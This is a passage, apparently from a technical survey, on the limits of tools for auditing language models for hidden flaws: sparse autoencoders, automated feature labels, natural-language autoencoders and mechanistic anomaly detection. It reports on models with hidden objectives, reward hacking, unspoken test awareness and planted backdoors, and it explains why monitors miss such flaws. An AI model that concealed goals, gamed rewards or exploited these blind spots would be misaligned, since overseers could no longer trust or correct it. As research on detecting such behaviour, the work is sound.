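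When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, with one finding just 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, the most common directions were active on about 1 sample in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 316,000. All four types explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others only 7 to 9 per cent.

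Most of the directions the SAEs recovered were among the most common. An SAE that found exactly the most common 8 per cent would miss every direction active on fewer than about 1 sample in 35. This cut-off applies only to the artificial data, but the tendency to miss rare directions is a problem for auditors, because the flaws they most need help with are often rare.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, while holding some of their parts at or near random starting values. They reported these scores, on which higher is better:

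| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels at predicting activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a given concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The most successful of these baselines is only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. That allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still align the baseline's directions with useful ones far more closely than chance would. When the directions were fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6.

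Completely fixed directions did as well as trained ones at detecting concepts in at least one comparison. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Some of the partly random SAEs also had features with sensible labels, such as words for kindness and other good traits. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the concept. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs in general.

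### The text that a dictionary learned from

SAEs tend to miss rare features because their training loss is an average over the training text. If a feature would be active on a share $p$ of the tokens and would lower the loss by $g$ each time, net of the penalty for its own activation, adding it lowers the average loss by $pg$. The dictionary has room for a limited number of features, so training favours those with a large $pg$. If the signs of a flaw never occur in the text, $p$ is zero, and adding a feature for that flaw does not lower the average loss, however large $g$ is.

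An auditor who happens to train an SAE on the right text has an advantage that is easy to overlook. For instance, an SAE is more likely to learn a feature for reward-model biases if its training text includes the flattering model's invented documents. The ready-made SAE for the Llama copy of the model was not trained on those documents, and its feature relevant to these biases otherwise responded mainly to technical text.

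Tests with auditing agents also suggest that the data matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate the flattering model. Agents with an NLA did better than agents with the baseline tools and, unlike those in earlier work, could succeed without the training data that had caused the flaw. Those data were also absent from the NLA's own training.

One explanation is that an NLA can combine words freely, while an SAE has a fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that SAEs can have gaps in coverage that are hard to predict.

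But an NLA also starts with much more knowledge than an SAE, because both of its language models begin as copies of the model whose activations they will describe. A copy of the flattering model would already contain whatever that model had learned from the invented documents, so leaving them out of the NLA's own training text does not fully remove their influence. The agents' success therefore shows that an NLA can help where the SAE's training data would be a problem, but not how much of the help comes from doing without a dictionary.

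The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested also have limits. They accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, and each reads a single layer in the middle or later part of the model. In the rhyming couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, turned the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to push the model towards the new rhyme. This worked only about half the time. One possible reason they suggest is that the plan may have more influence at another layer. An auditor who reads only one layer, with either an NLA or an SAE, could miss a flaw for the same reason.

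A developer can reduce the problem by training an SAE on the same data as the model, including reinforcement learning transcripts, but an outside auditor with a ready-made SAE usually can't. Even the developer may have to include extra copies of unusual material, which can be a tiny share of the general corpus, as the invented documents were in the auditing game.

### Flaws that are missing and flaws that are hard to see

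Most researchers who criticise SAEs on these grounds don't want to abandon them. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses, and Leask and colleagues also think SAEs may be useful without being complete. The auditing game supports this view, since Team 1 needed only one relevant feature to find the hidden objective, however many others the dictionary lacked. An incomplete dictionary matters more when an audit finds nothing, because the auditor then has to know which flaws the audit could have found.

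Some flaws become harder to detect but can still appear. If the dictionary splits a property that the model mentions too often into seven equally common features, each feature is active one-seventh as often. An auditor who looks at the features separately then needs about seven times as much text to detect the same proportional increase. Splitting can also make a flaw easier to find. For example, a feature for Friday alone helps if the model makes mistakes only about Fridays.

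Other flaws are out of reach, at least until the auditor changes the method:

| The flaw | What the auditor sees in the features | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves no trace at the layer the SAE reads | Nothing | Another layer, or the model's answers |
| Changes where features are active but not how often | Nothing, if the auditor compares only totals | Comparing the models word by word |
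| Lies wholly outside the dictionary's directions | Nothing | The reconstruction error |
| Depends on a middle value, or on several features together | Features that also respond to harmless text | Testing combinations of features |
| Is rare in the SAE's training text | Often no feature, or one with an unrelated label | Training on more relevant text |

The reconstruction error deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it contains what the dictionary left out. Leask and colleagues compared the error on text where the larger SAE's "make sure" feature was inactive with the error on text where it was active. The smaller SAE, which lacked this feature, had an average error of 2.70 on the inactive text and 3.29 on the active text. An auditor who noticed the increase could have examined the active text and perhaps worked out what was missing. But the larger SAE's error also rose, from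 2.23 to 2.52, even though it had the feature, so a higher error doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks a feature.

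## How feature labels bring in the labeller's expectations

Auditors usually read or search feature labels instead of inspecting the features, so they can miss a flaw that has its own feature if the label describes something else. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces the usual labelling method to Bills and others (2023), who had GPT-4 label the neurons (single internal units) of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Researchers now use this method for SAE features too.

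### From example texts to a label

The labeller needs texts on which the feature is active, so someone has to choose a corpus and run the model on it. The studies that Feldhus and Kopf survey used general web text, conversations with chatbots and physics papers, among other things. A label can only describe what occurs in the corpus. Suppose a feature is active on legal citations and also when a chatbot hides a mistake from its user. If the corpus is web text, which contains many citations and few such conversations, the label will probably be about citations.

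The next choice is which active texts to show the labeller. The simplest method is to show those on which the feature is most active. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts a feature's active texts into four groups by strength and draws five from each. If a feature is strongly active on chocolate recipes and weakly active on other reward-model biases, its top 20 texts would produce a label about chocolate. The wider sample might reveal the other biases, but it could also confuse the labeller if the weak activity is noise.

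The labeller then has to describe what the texts share, usually in one short English phrase. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a feature in Google's Gemma 2 whose first label gave the topic, expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but missed that the feature activated mainly on informal French. For another feature, no single phrase was adequate, because "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research fitted about equally well.

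Feldhus and Kopf say that labels are also highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the choice of labelling model, and that language models often write labels that are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, by having a language model write texts to fit each label and checking whether these texts activated the feature. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, scored 21 out of 100, while labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40. Two auditors searching the same dictionary could therefore reach different conclusions if one used the default labels and the other used Claude's.

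### What a high score can hide

Kim and colleagues use three scores to measure how well a label predicts a feature's activity. For the detection score, a language model reads the label and decides which texts in a mixed set activate the feature. For the fuzzing score, the model is given texts with some words marked and decides whether those words activate the feature. The embedding score compares numerical representations of the label and the texts, so no language model has to make these decisions. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

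These scores are lenient towards labels that are too broad, because the inactive texts are a random sample. Let $a$ be the share of active texts that fit the label, $b$ the share of inactive texts that fit it, and $p$ the share of all texts on which the feature is active. If the test set is half active and half inactive, a judge who applies the label perfectly is right with probability

$$\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}, \qquad\text{while}\qquad P(\text{active}\mid\text{fits the label})=\frac{a\,p}{a\,p+b\,(1-p)}.$$

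Suppose a feature is active only when the model flatters a user about politics, which happens in 1 text in 1,000, and the labeller calls it "politics". Suppose also that 5 per cent of the other texts are political. If a judge uses the label to predict which texts activate the feature, and half the test texts do, the judge is right 97.5 per cent of the time. Yet only about 2 per cent of all political texts activate the feature. An auditor who found this feature more active after retraining would conclude that the model now talks more about politics.

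Bills and others used a score that is harder to do well on. They had a language model use the label to predict how active a neuron would be on each token, then measured the correlation with its real activity. Feldhus and Kopf report that only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached 0.8, and add that even a high score may owe more to the predicting model's skill than to the label. A low score is also ambiguous, because either the label may be poor or the feature may be hard to interpret. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that scoring a feature through a one-sentence label mixes up these two problems, and proposes scoring features without labels.

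Kim and colleagues tried to separate these causes. Three interpretability researchers used their software to diagnose all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had three labels, each written by a different language model.

| Diagnosis | What is wrong | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
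| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | The texts have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | Nothing | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |

Only the first two failures come from the labeller, while noisy activation and incoherent splitting come from the SAE. In one case of splitting, a feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The labels looked fine until an expert compared the two features.

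The counts are rough because each expert gave a final diagnosis by hand to only about 100 features or fewer, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest. The figures for missed syntax and missed context are based on two to six hand-labelled features per expert, and Kim and colleagues call the diagnosis of individual features unreliable. But all three experts agreed that noisy activation was the most common failure, at about 45 per cent of the dictionary.

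The scores alone would have missed most of the noisy features. Kim and colleagues built a reference set of 233 features, which one of them labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. When they replaced the experts with simple cut-offs on the scores, the cut-offs passed 58 per cent of the set's noisy features as well explained and correctly diagnosed only 10 per cent. The experts recognised between 67 and 87 per cent. So a labeller can produce an acceptable phrase for texts in which a careful reader finds no common pattern, and the usual scores may not reveal the problem.

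The experts also had expectations. One of them read the phrases on which the three labels agreed before looking at the texts, and later reversed three decisions made that way. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". The expert searched the texts for this idea, found few matches and rejected the labels, then noticed that wordings such as "citation omitted" did fit. The other two experts looked at the texts first and did not have this problem.

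### Readable features in an untrained model

A label can also be accurate without revealing anything about what the model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues had randomised parts of the SAE, but Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model itself in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, which in one version had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained SAEs on the activations and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE.

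In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where the input was new random noise each time a word appeared. For the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low. Several measures of reconstruction quality also did not clearly distinguish random from trained models.

A random network can't have learned anything about politics or flattery, but it still processes the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find features for single words, which are easy to label and predict. Heap and colleagues checked this with the entropy of each feature's activity,

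$$H=-\sum_t q_t\log q_t ,$$

where $q_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$. $H$ is zero if the feature is active on only one token, and grows as the activity spreads over more. It was generally lower for the random models. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, and some features were active on many different words and still had accurate labels.

One feature from a random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". These examples shared only a string of letters, but the labeller gave the feature a meaning, describing it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

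Heap and colleagues argue that high average scores can't show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, though they leave open the possibility that SAEs do. They recommend random models as a routine comparison. An auditor could make the same comparison for a single finding. If a similar feature appears in a randomised copy of the model, the finding probably reflects the text rather than anything the model learned.

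### Where an NLA gets its words

An NLA has no separate labeller, but its descriptions also depend on examples that another model wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train its two parts together. The verbaliser $V$, with adjustable weights $\phi$, writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and the reconstructor $R$, with weights $\theta$, rebuilds the activation from $z$. Training tries to minimise

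$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V_\phi(\cdot\mid h)}\!\left[\lVert h-R_\theta(z)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely the smaller the error it leads to.

This loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, since a private code that only the reconstructor could decode would work just as well. Readability comes mainly from the summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 that the researchers used before the main training. Claude listed the four or five features a language model would rely on to continue a text cut off at a random place. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists.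 After this stage alone, the reconstructions explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, roughly half of what the finished NLAs achieved.

In some early runs without this stage, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved, so an auditor can't rely on reconstruction to keep an NLA readable. With the summaries and a penalty on large changes to the verbaliser, the text stayed readable, though the writing got worse as training went on.

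The summaries left their mark on the NLA's descriptions, which still have short paragraphs with headings after training. Claude was also prompted to finish each summary with the end of the text, and the NLA's description of the rhyming couplet ends with a paragraph on the final token. The prompt listed ten types of feature as inspiration, including unclosed brackets, genre and narrative momentum. None of them concerned the model's goals or whether it suspects a test, yet NLA descriptions later mentioned both graders and tests, so the summaries evidently didn't confine the NLA to the listed types. It is harder to tell whether they made the NLA less likely to mention some things, because nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains.

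Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions carried information in a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

An NLA's description can still contain false claims. Researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in descriptions of ordinary texts, then deleted claims one at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, and among the false claims, those related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The name may still have helped the reconstructor, since it suggests the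 right country and period, so the training loss probably does little to discourage this kind of error. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry most that the verbaliser could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may fill a gap with whatever usually appears alongside the rest of the content. An SAE has much less capacity to do this, but the model that labels its features can do it.

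### An open-ended tool with a targeted reader

There are too many NLA descriptions to read in full, so researchers sometimes have another language model search them for something specific. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, ran the NLA on them, and gave every description to the grader model. If the grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness.

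The grader flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its answers. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, the grader flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

An open-ended tool produces the description, but the grader checks it only for references to a test. If the NLA reported that the model believed the user was a child, the grader would ignore it. The researchers also had to decide what counts as a reference to a test, which they found difficult because a description can mention an exam format without implying that the model thinks it is being examined. They counted "Genre is 2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context" as awareness, but not a description of an Indian chemistry exam format.

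Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent. But one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so even a low rate of false alarms can flag many transcripts. If the grader wrongly flagged 3 per cent of descriptions at random, it would flag $1-0.97^{50}$, or about 78 per cent, of all transcripts. It flagged only 4 per cent of the coding transcripts, so its false alarm rate on ordinary work must be much lower than 3 per cent. False alarms could still be more common on text that looks like an exam, where the researchers most need the measure.

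The researchers tested the measure in two other ways. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same. This would fit the model having become less suspicious, but the rewriting also removed the exam format that might confuse the grader. The second test is better in this respect because it left the prompts unchanged. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations.

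They recommend using the measure only for comparisons. A result of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. On an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure was even lower than the share of transcripts in which the model voiced suspicion, apparently because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage.

### Token patterns and response habits

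The labeller's influence also shows when two methods describe the same difference between models. Kempf and colleagues compared two methods using answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts. One was an SAE method adapted from the one Jiang and colleagues used on Grok 4. The other used a language model to compare answers side by side, much like the baseline in Jiang and colleagues' study.

| Models compared | Language-model description | SAE description |
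|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful or unethical actions |
| Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Uses tables to organise information | Uses more of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up tables |

Most auditors would take the first description of Qwen as a warning and could easily dismiss the second as a remark about grammar. Language models rated how abstract the descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the two about tables scored 3.0 and 1.33. A third method, which looked for the tokens where two models' predictions differed most, also found mainly formatting.

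Only the language-model method detected that the retrained Qwen gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. An SAE feature describes what is present at a single token, so it doesn't capture the brevity of a whole answer. The SAE method did better on details. It directly reported that the newer Gemini version used more mathematical notation, which the language-model method picked up only indirectly.

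Kempf and colleagues tested each description on 500 new prompts. A language model judged which of the two answers fitted the description better, or whether neither did. They defined

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{\text{prompts where it fits either model}}{\text{all prompts}}, \qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{prompts where it fits the predicted model}}{\text{prompts where it fits either model}}.$$

The two methods did about equally well on both measures. The description of Qwen's harmful advice was 100 per cent accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4 per cent, or 17 prompts. A researcher who ranked descriptions by frequency would put it below many harmless habits of style.

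Neither method found the planted flaw in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume its user is a woman. Few of the prompts gave the model a chance to show this assumption, and Kempf and colleagues later found that its answers to the prompts never stated it. Both methods instead reported that the answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the training.

### Testing a label, and what the tests miss

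Defenders of automated labels can reply that the labeller's expectations don't matter because anyone can test a label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a system that runs such tests. For each label, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, measures the feature's activity on them, and revises the label. Similar prompts make a stricter test than random ones. In the invented example about political flattery, political texts without flattery would show that the label "politics" is wrong.

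A revised label ranked first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the system made up to four revisions, and if all five labels were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance. The individual corrections are better evidence. For example, one showed that the troubleshooting feature responds to informal French.

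In the test that He and colleagues use, a language model writes texts from a feature's label, which can reveal that the label is too vague. One feature had the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text about web pages written to fit it produced an activity of 0. A text written from a more specific label, about the programming language Dart, produced an activity of 135.5, above the feature's highest recorded value of 80.6.

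Researchers can also test a description by intervening in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a system prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the edited text back into an activation, and pushed the model in the resulting direction. It then gave odd numbers more often than when pushed in a random direction. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, although the behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

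A label may predict when a feature is active without accurately describing what the feature does. He and colleagues also scored how well labels described a feature's effect on the model's output. In the layer of Gemma 2 9B where Claude's labels nearly doubled the score for activating the feature, they raised the output score only from 62.7 to 63.3. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system can also run interventions, but by default it doesn't use them to choose between labels.

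All these tests are better at catching a false label than an incomplete one. Suppose 98 per cent of the texts that activate a feature are about chemistry, and in the other 2 per cent the model is exploiting a reward-model bias. A labeller who sees 20 random examples has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no exploitation, in which case they will write "chemistry". Texts written to fit this label will activate the feature. If 1 per cent of inactive texts are also about chemistry, a judge who applies the label perfectly will be right 98.5 per cent of the time. Pushing the model along the feature's direction might reveal the problem, but only if the auditor tries it on prompts where there is a bias to exploit.

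## How the reference distribution decides what looks abnormal

An auditor can learn little from even an accurate feature label without knowing how active the feature normally is. That requires a reference distribution, the data or model behaviour that the auditor treats as normal. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". An open-ended auditor can leave the anomaly unspecified but still needs a concept of normality.

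### Distance from normal

Many detectors score an observation by its Mahalanobis distance from the reference data:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)} .$$

Here $x$ is the observation, such as an activation, and $\mu$ is the average of the reference data. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a table of how much each entry of $x$ varies and how the entries vary together. If $x$ is a single number, $D(x)$ is the number of standard deviations between $x$ and the average.

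Suppose a feature for praise is 3 units more active than average on one of a model's answers. If the reference data are answers to technical questions, on which the feature has a standard deviation of 1 unit, the answer is 3 standard deviations above average. In a normal distribution, only about 0.3 per cent of observations are at least that far from the average. If the reference data are comments on users' poems, with the same average but a standard deviation of 3 units, the answer is only 1 standard deviation above average, and about 32 per cent of observations are at least that far from it. An auditor would probably flag the answer in the first case but not in the second.

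The reference data also determine which combinations of features look odd. For example, two features might represent politeness and agreement with the user, each with a variance of 1. An answer 2 units above average on both has a distance of 2.8 if the features are independent in the reference data. If their correlation is 0.9, the distance falls to 2.1, while an equally polite answer that is 2 units below average on agreement has a distance of 8.9. So if the reference model nearly always agrees with users when it is polite, polite disagreement will look more abnormal than polite agreement.

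Some anomalies depend on context. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a freezing day, which is normal in the Antarctic but not in the Amazon rainforest. Similarly, an answer in Russian is normal in a large collection of chats but not after a prompt in English. Other anomalies exist only in groups, such as a hundred chocolate recipes in a row, each of which would be normal alone. An auditor can miss the first kind by ignoring the prompts and the second by scoring answers one at a time.

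### Low density is not a neutral definition

An auditor who calls an observation abnormal because it lies where the reference data are sparse, and so has low probability density, still has to make such choices, because density depends on how the auditor represents the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this problem remains even if the auditor knows the density exactly.

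Suppose the lengths of a model's answers average 500 tokens and, treating length as continuous, have density $p(x)=e^{-x/500}/500$. A 5-token answer then has 2.7 times the density of a 500-token answer, so very short answers look the most normal. If the auditor records the logarithm of the length instead, the 500-token answer has 37 times the density of the 5-token one, so the same very short answers look abnormal.

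The general rule for one number is that if $z=f(x)$, and $f$ is smooth and never gives two observations the same value, then

$$p_Z(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Density falls where $f$ spreads observations apart and rises where it pushes them together. If $f$ is the cumulative distribution function, it maps each length $x$ to the share of reference answers of length $x$ or less. A length of 5 becomes 0.01, 500 becomes 0.63 and 3,000 becomes 0.998. The slope of $f$ at $x$ is $p_X(x)$, so the new density is $p_X(x)/p_X(x)=1$ everywhere, and no answer has a lower density than any other.

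An auditor could still flag the answers closest to 0 or 1, but that is another choice. Le Lan and Dinh point out that there are infinitely many ways to divide a distribution into 95 per cent normal and 5 per cent abnormal. The auditor could flag the longest answers, the shortest, or a thin slice from the middle.

They also prove that a change of representation can produce any ranking. Let $p$ be a positive density on a convex region, and let $s$ be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Then there is a continuous, reversible transformation $f$ such that the transformed density at $f(x)$ is $s(x)$. If $x$ is a single number, any $f$ with slope $p/s$ works, because dividing $p$ by this slope gives $s$. If $x$ is a list of numbers, $f$ only has to change one of them.

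A transformation can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point even while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, as long as the points have two or more entries. The proof uses a local rotation, much as the disentanglement theorem uses a rotation to mix causes.

These are worst cases, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design their data to hide anomalies, but they add that data often come from a process nobody fully understands. This is true of a language model's activations. The Mahalanobis distance is more robust than density in one respect, because it stays the same under any reversible transformation that only takes weighted sums, as long as the auditor recalculates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. It can change under curved transformations such as taking logarithms.

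### What an uninformed detector assumes

Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in comparing two densities. If $p(x)$ is the density of normal observations, $q(x)$ that of anomalies, and $\pi$ the share of anomalies, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{anomalous}\mid x)}{P(\text{normal}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

Changing the representation divides $q$ and $p$ by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But to use the ratio, the auditor has to specify how anomalies are distributed, which an open-ended auditor would rather not do.

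Even an "uninformed" detector that flags low density assumes that $q$ is constant, because ranking observations by low $p(x)$ gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio only when $q$ is constant. Le Lan and Dinh credit the computer scientist Christopher Bishop with this interpretation, under which the detector assumes that anomalies are spread uniformly.

A uniform distribution isn't neutral either, because it depends on the scale used to measure the answers. If abnormal answers are spread uniformly over lengths from 1 to 10,000 tokens, about 1 per cent are shorter than 100 tokens, but if they are spread uniformly over the logarithm of length, half are. Similarly, an auditor who gives every feature an equal share of the error rate has still chosen a weighting. Le Lan and Dinh also cite a proof that no test can beat chance at telling normal data from outliers of a completely unspecified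 kind.

A detector that tries to cover everything also becomes less sensitive to each individual property. *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) gives the example of an explorer sorting stones in a mine, where one stone is the largest, another the hardest and a third the softest. The more properties the explorer considers, the less an unusual value of any one of them affects the ranking.

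Their model has $d$ independent properties, each with variance 1. An anomaly is shifted by $\Delta$ standard deviations on one property and is normal on the rest. The detector flags observations that are far from the average overall, which here means a large Mahalanobis distance. For large $d$,

$$\text{share of anomalies caught}-\text{false alarm rate}\ \approx\ \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{4\pi d}}\;e^{-y^2/2},$$

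where $\pi$ is now the usual constant 3.14 and $y$ sets the threshold (1.64 for 5 per cent false alarms). The advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. For an anomaly of 3 standard deviations, exact or near-exact calculation gives these figures:

| Properties in the score | Anomalies caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 2,304 (the length of a Gemma 2 2B activation) | 6.5% |

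Reiss and colleagues conclude that no detector can catch every type of anomaly, and that a detector needs a prior about which properties are relevant. They admit that this conflicts with the purpose of looking for anomalies, since the interesting ones are unlikely to fit that prior.

The theorem, however, applies to scores that add all the properties together. An auditor could test each of the 2,304 properties separately with a Bonferroni correction. For a shift of 6 standard deviations on one property, this catches 96 per cent of anomalies, against 13 per cent for the combined score. But if a shift of the same total size is divided evenly among all the properties, the separate tests catch only about 6 per cent, while the combined score catches 13 per cent. Testing features one at a time therefore avoids much of the dilution only if the flaw is concentrated in a few features, so an auditor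 who relies on it is making an assumption about the flaw's form.

Reiss and colleagues found the same problem in practice with image models. On photographs of faces, detectors were good at noticing an unusual camera angle or an unfamiliar person but struggled with unusual expressions. On several tasks, a simple classifier trained on labelled anomalies did much better with the same representations. The representations therefore contained the information needed to detect these anomalies, but the open-ended detectors gave too much weight to other information.

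### Looking for anomalies inside a language model

Researchers have tried this kind of detection on language models under the name mechanistic anomaly detection. It aims to flag responses that the model produced in an unusual way, without knowing in advance what to look for. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B that they had trained to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it named one like "Bob".

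The reference distribution was a trusted set of easy questions with Alice-like names. The researchers recorded the models' activations on this set, then scored harder questions with new names of both types. They also tried SAE features and estimates of how much the answer would change if they altered parts of the activations. One SAE score counted the features that were active on a test question but never on the trusted set.

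They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random Bob question scores as more anomalous than a random Alice question. Guessing gives 0.5. Using the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the average was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama, but the averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average over detectors | Llama, average over detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
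| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob on the population and sentiment tasks, so there was a difference to detect. It had not learned the difference on some other tasks, so we can learn little about the detectors from their failures there.

An average AUROC of 0.82 can also mean far more false alarms than detected anomalies. If scores for anomalous and ordinary responses are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with this AUROC catches about 35 per cent of anomalies at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If 100 of 100,000 responses are anomalous, it will flag about 35 of them along with roughly 5,000 ordinary responses. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones.

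Switching to SAE features made little difference. On Llama, the detector that counts new features averaged 0.74, the same as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The two detectors succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.99. Le Lan and Dinh proved that the choice of representation can matter enormously, but in this experiment it mattered less than the task.

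The contents of the trusted set can affect what a detector flags as abnormal. In an earlier version of the test used by Johnston and colleagues, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every faulty one used Bob. When they added more names, detection on Mistral generally became harder, sometimes much harder. They suspect the detectors had partly been recognising the name. If everyone in the reference data is called Alice, anyone called Bob is an anomaly, whether or not the model reasons differently about him.

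In one set of science questions, more than 99 per cent of the trusted ones happened to have the answer "true", while more than 99 per cent of the harder test questions had the answer "false". Even normal test questions therefore differed sharply from the reference data, which may help explain why detectors on Mistral averaged only 0.52.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, also use trusted examples but compare them with a response in a different way. They make about 1,000 small changes to the model's weights. After each change, they measure the model's loss on the response it originally gave and on every trusted example. If the response relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. The score is the average correlation,

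$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big),$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the trusted examples, $\hat y$ is the model's original response to $x$, $\ell$ is the loss, and the correlation is over the changed weights $w$. A low score signals an anomaly.

They tested the method on versions of Gemma 2 2B with a planted backdoor, a hostile reply that appears only under a particular condition. The table gives AUROC for fully trained backdoors, with 313 trusted examples:

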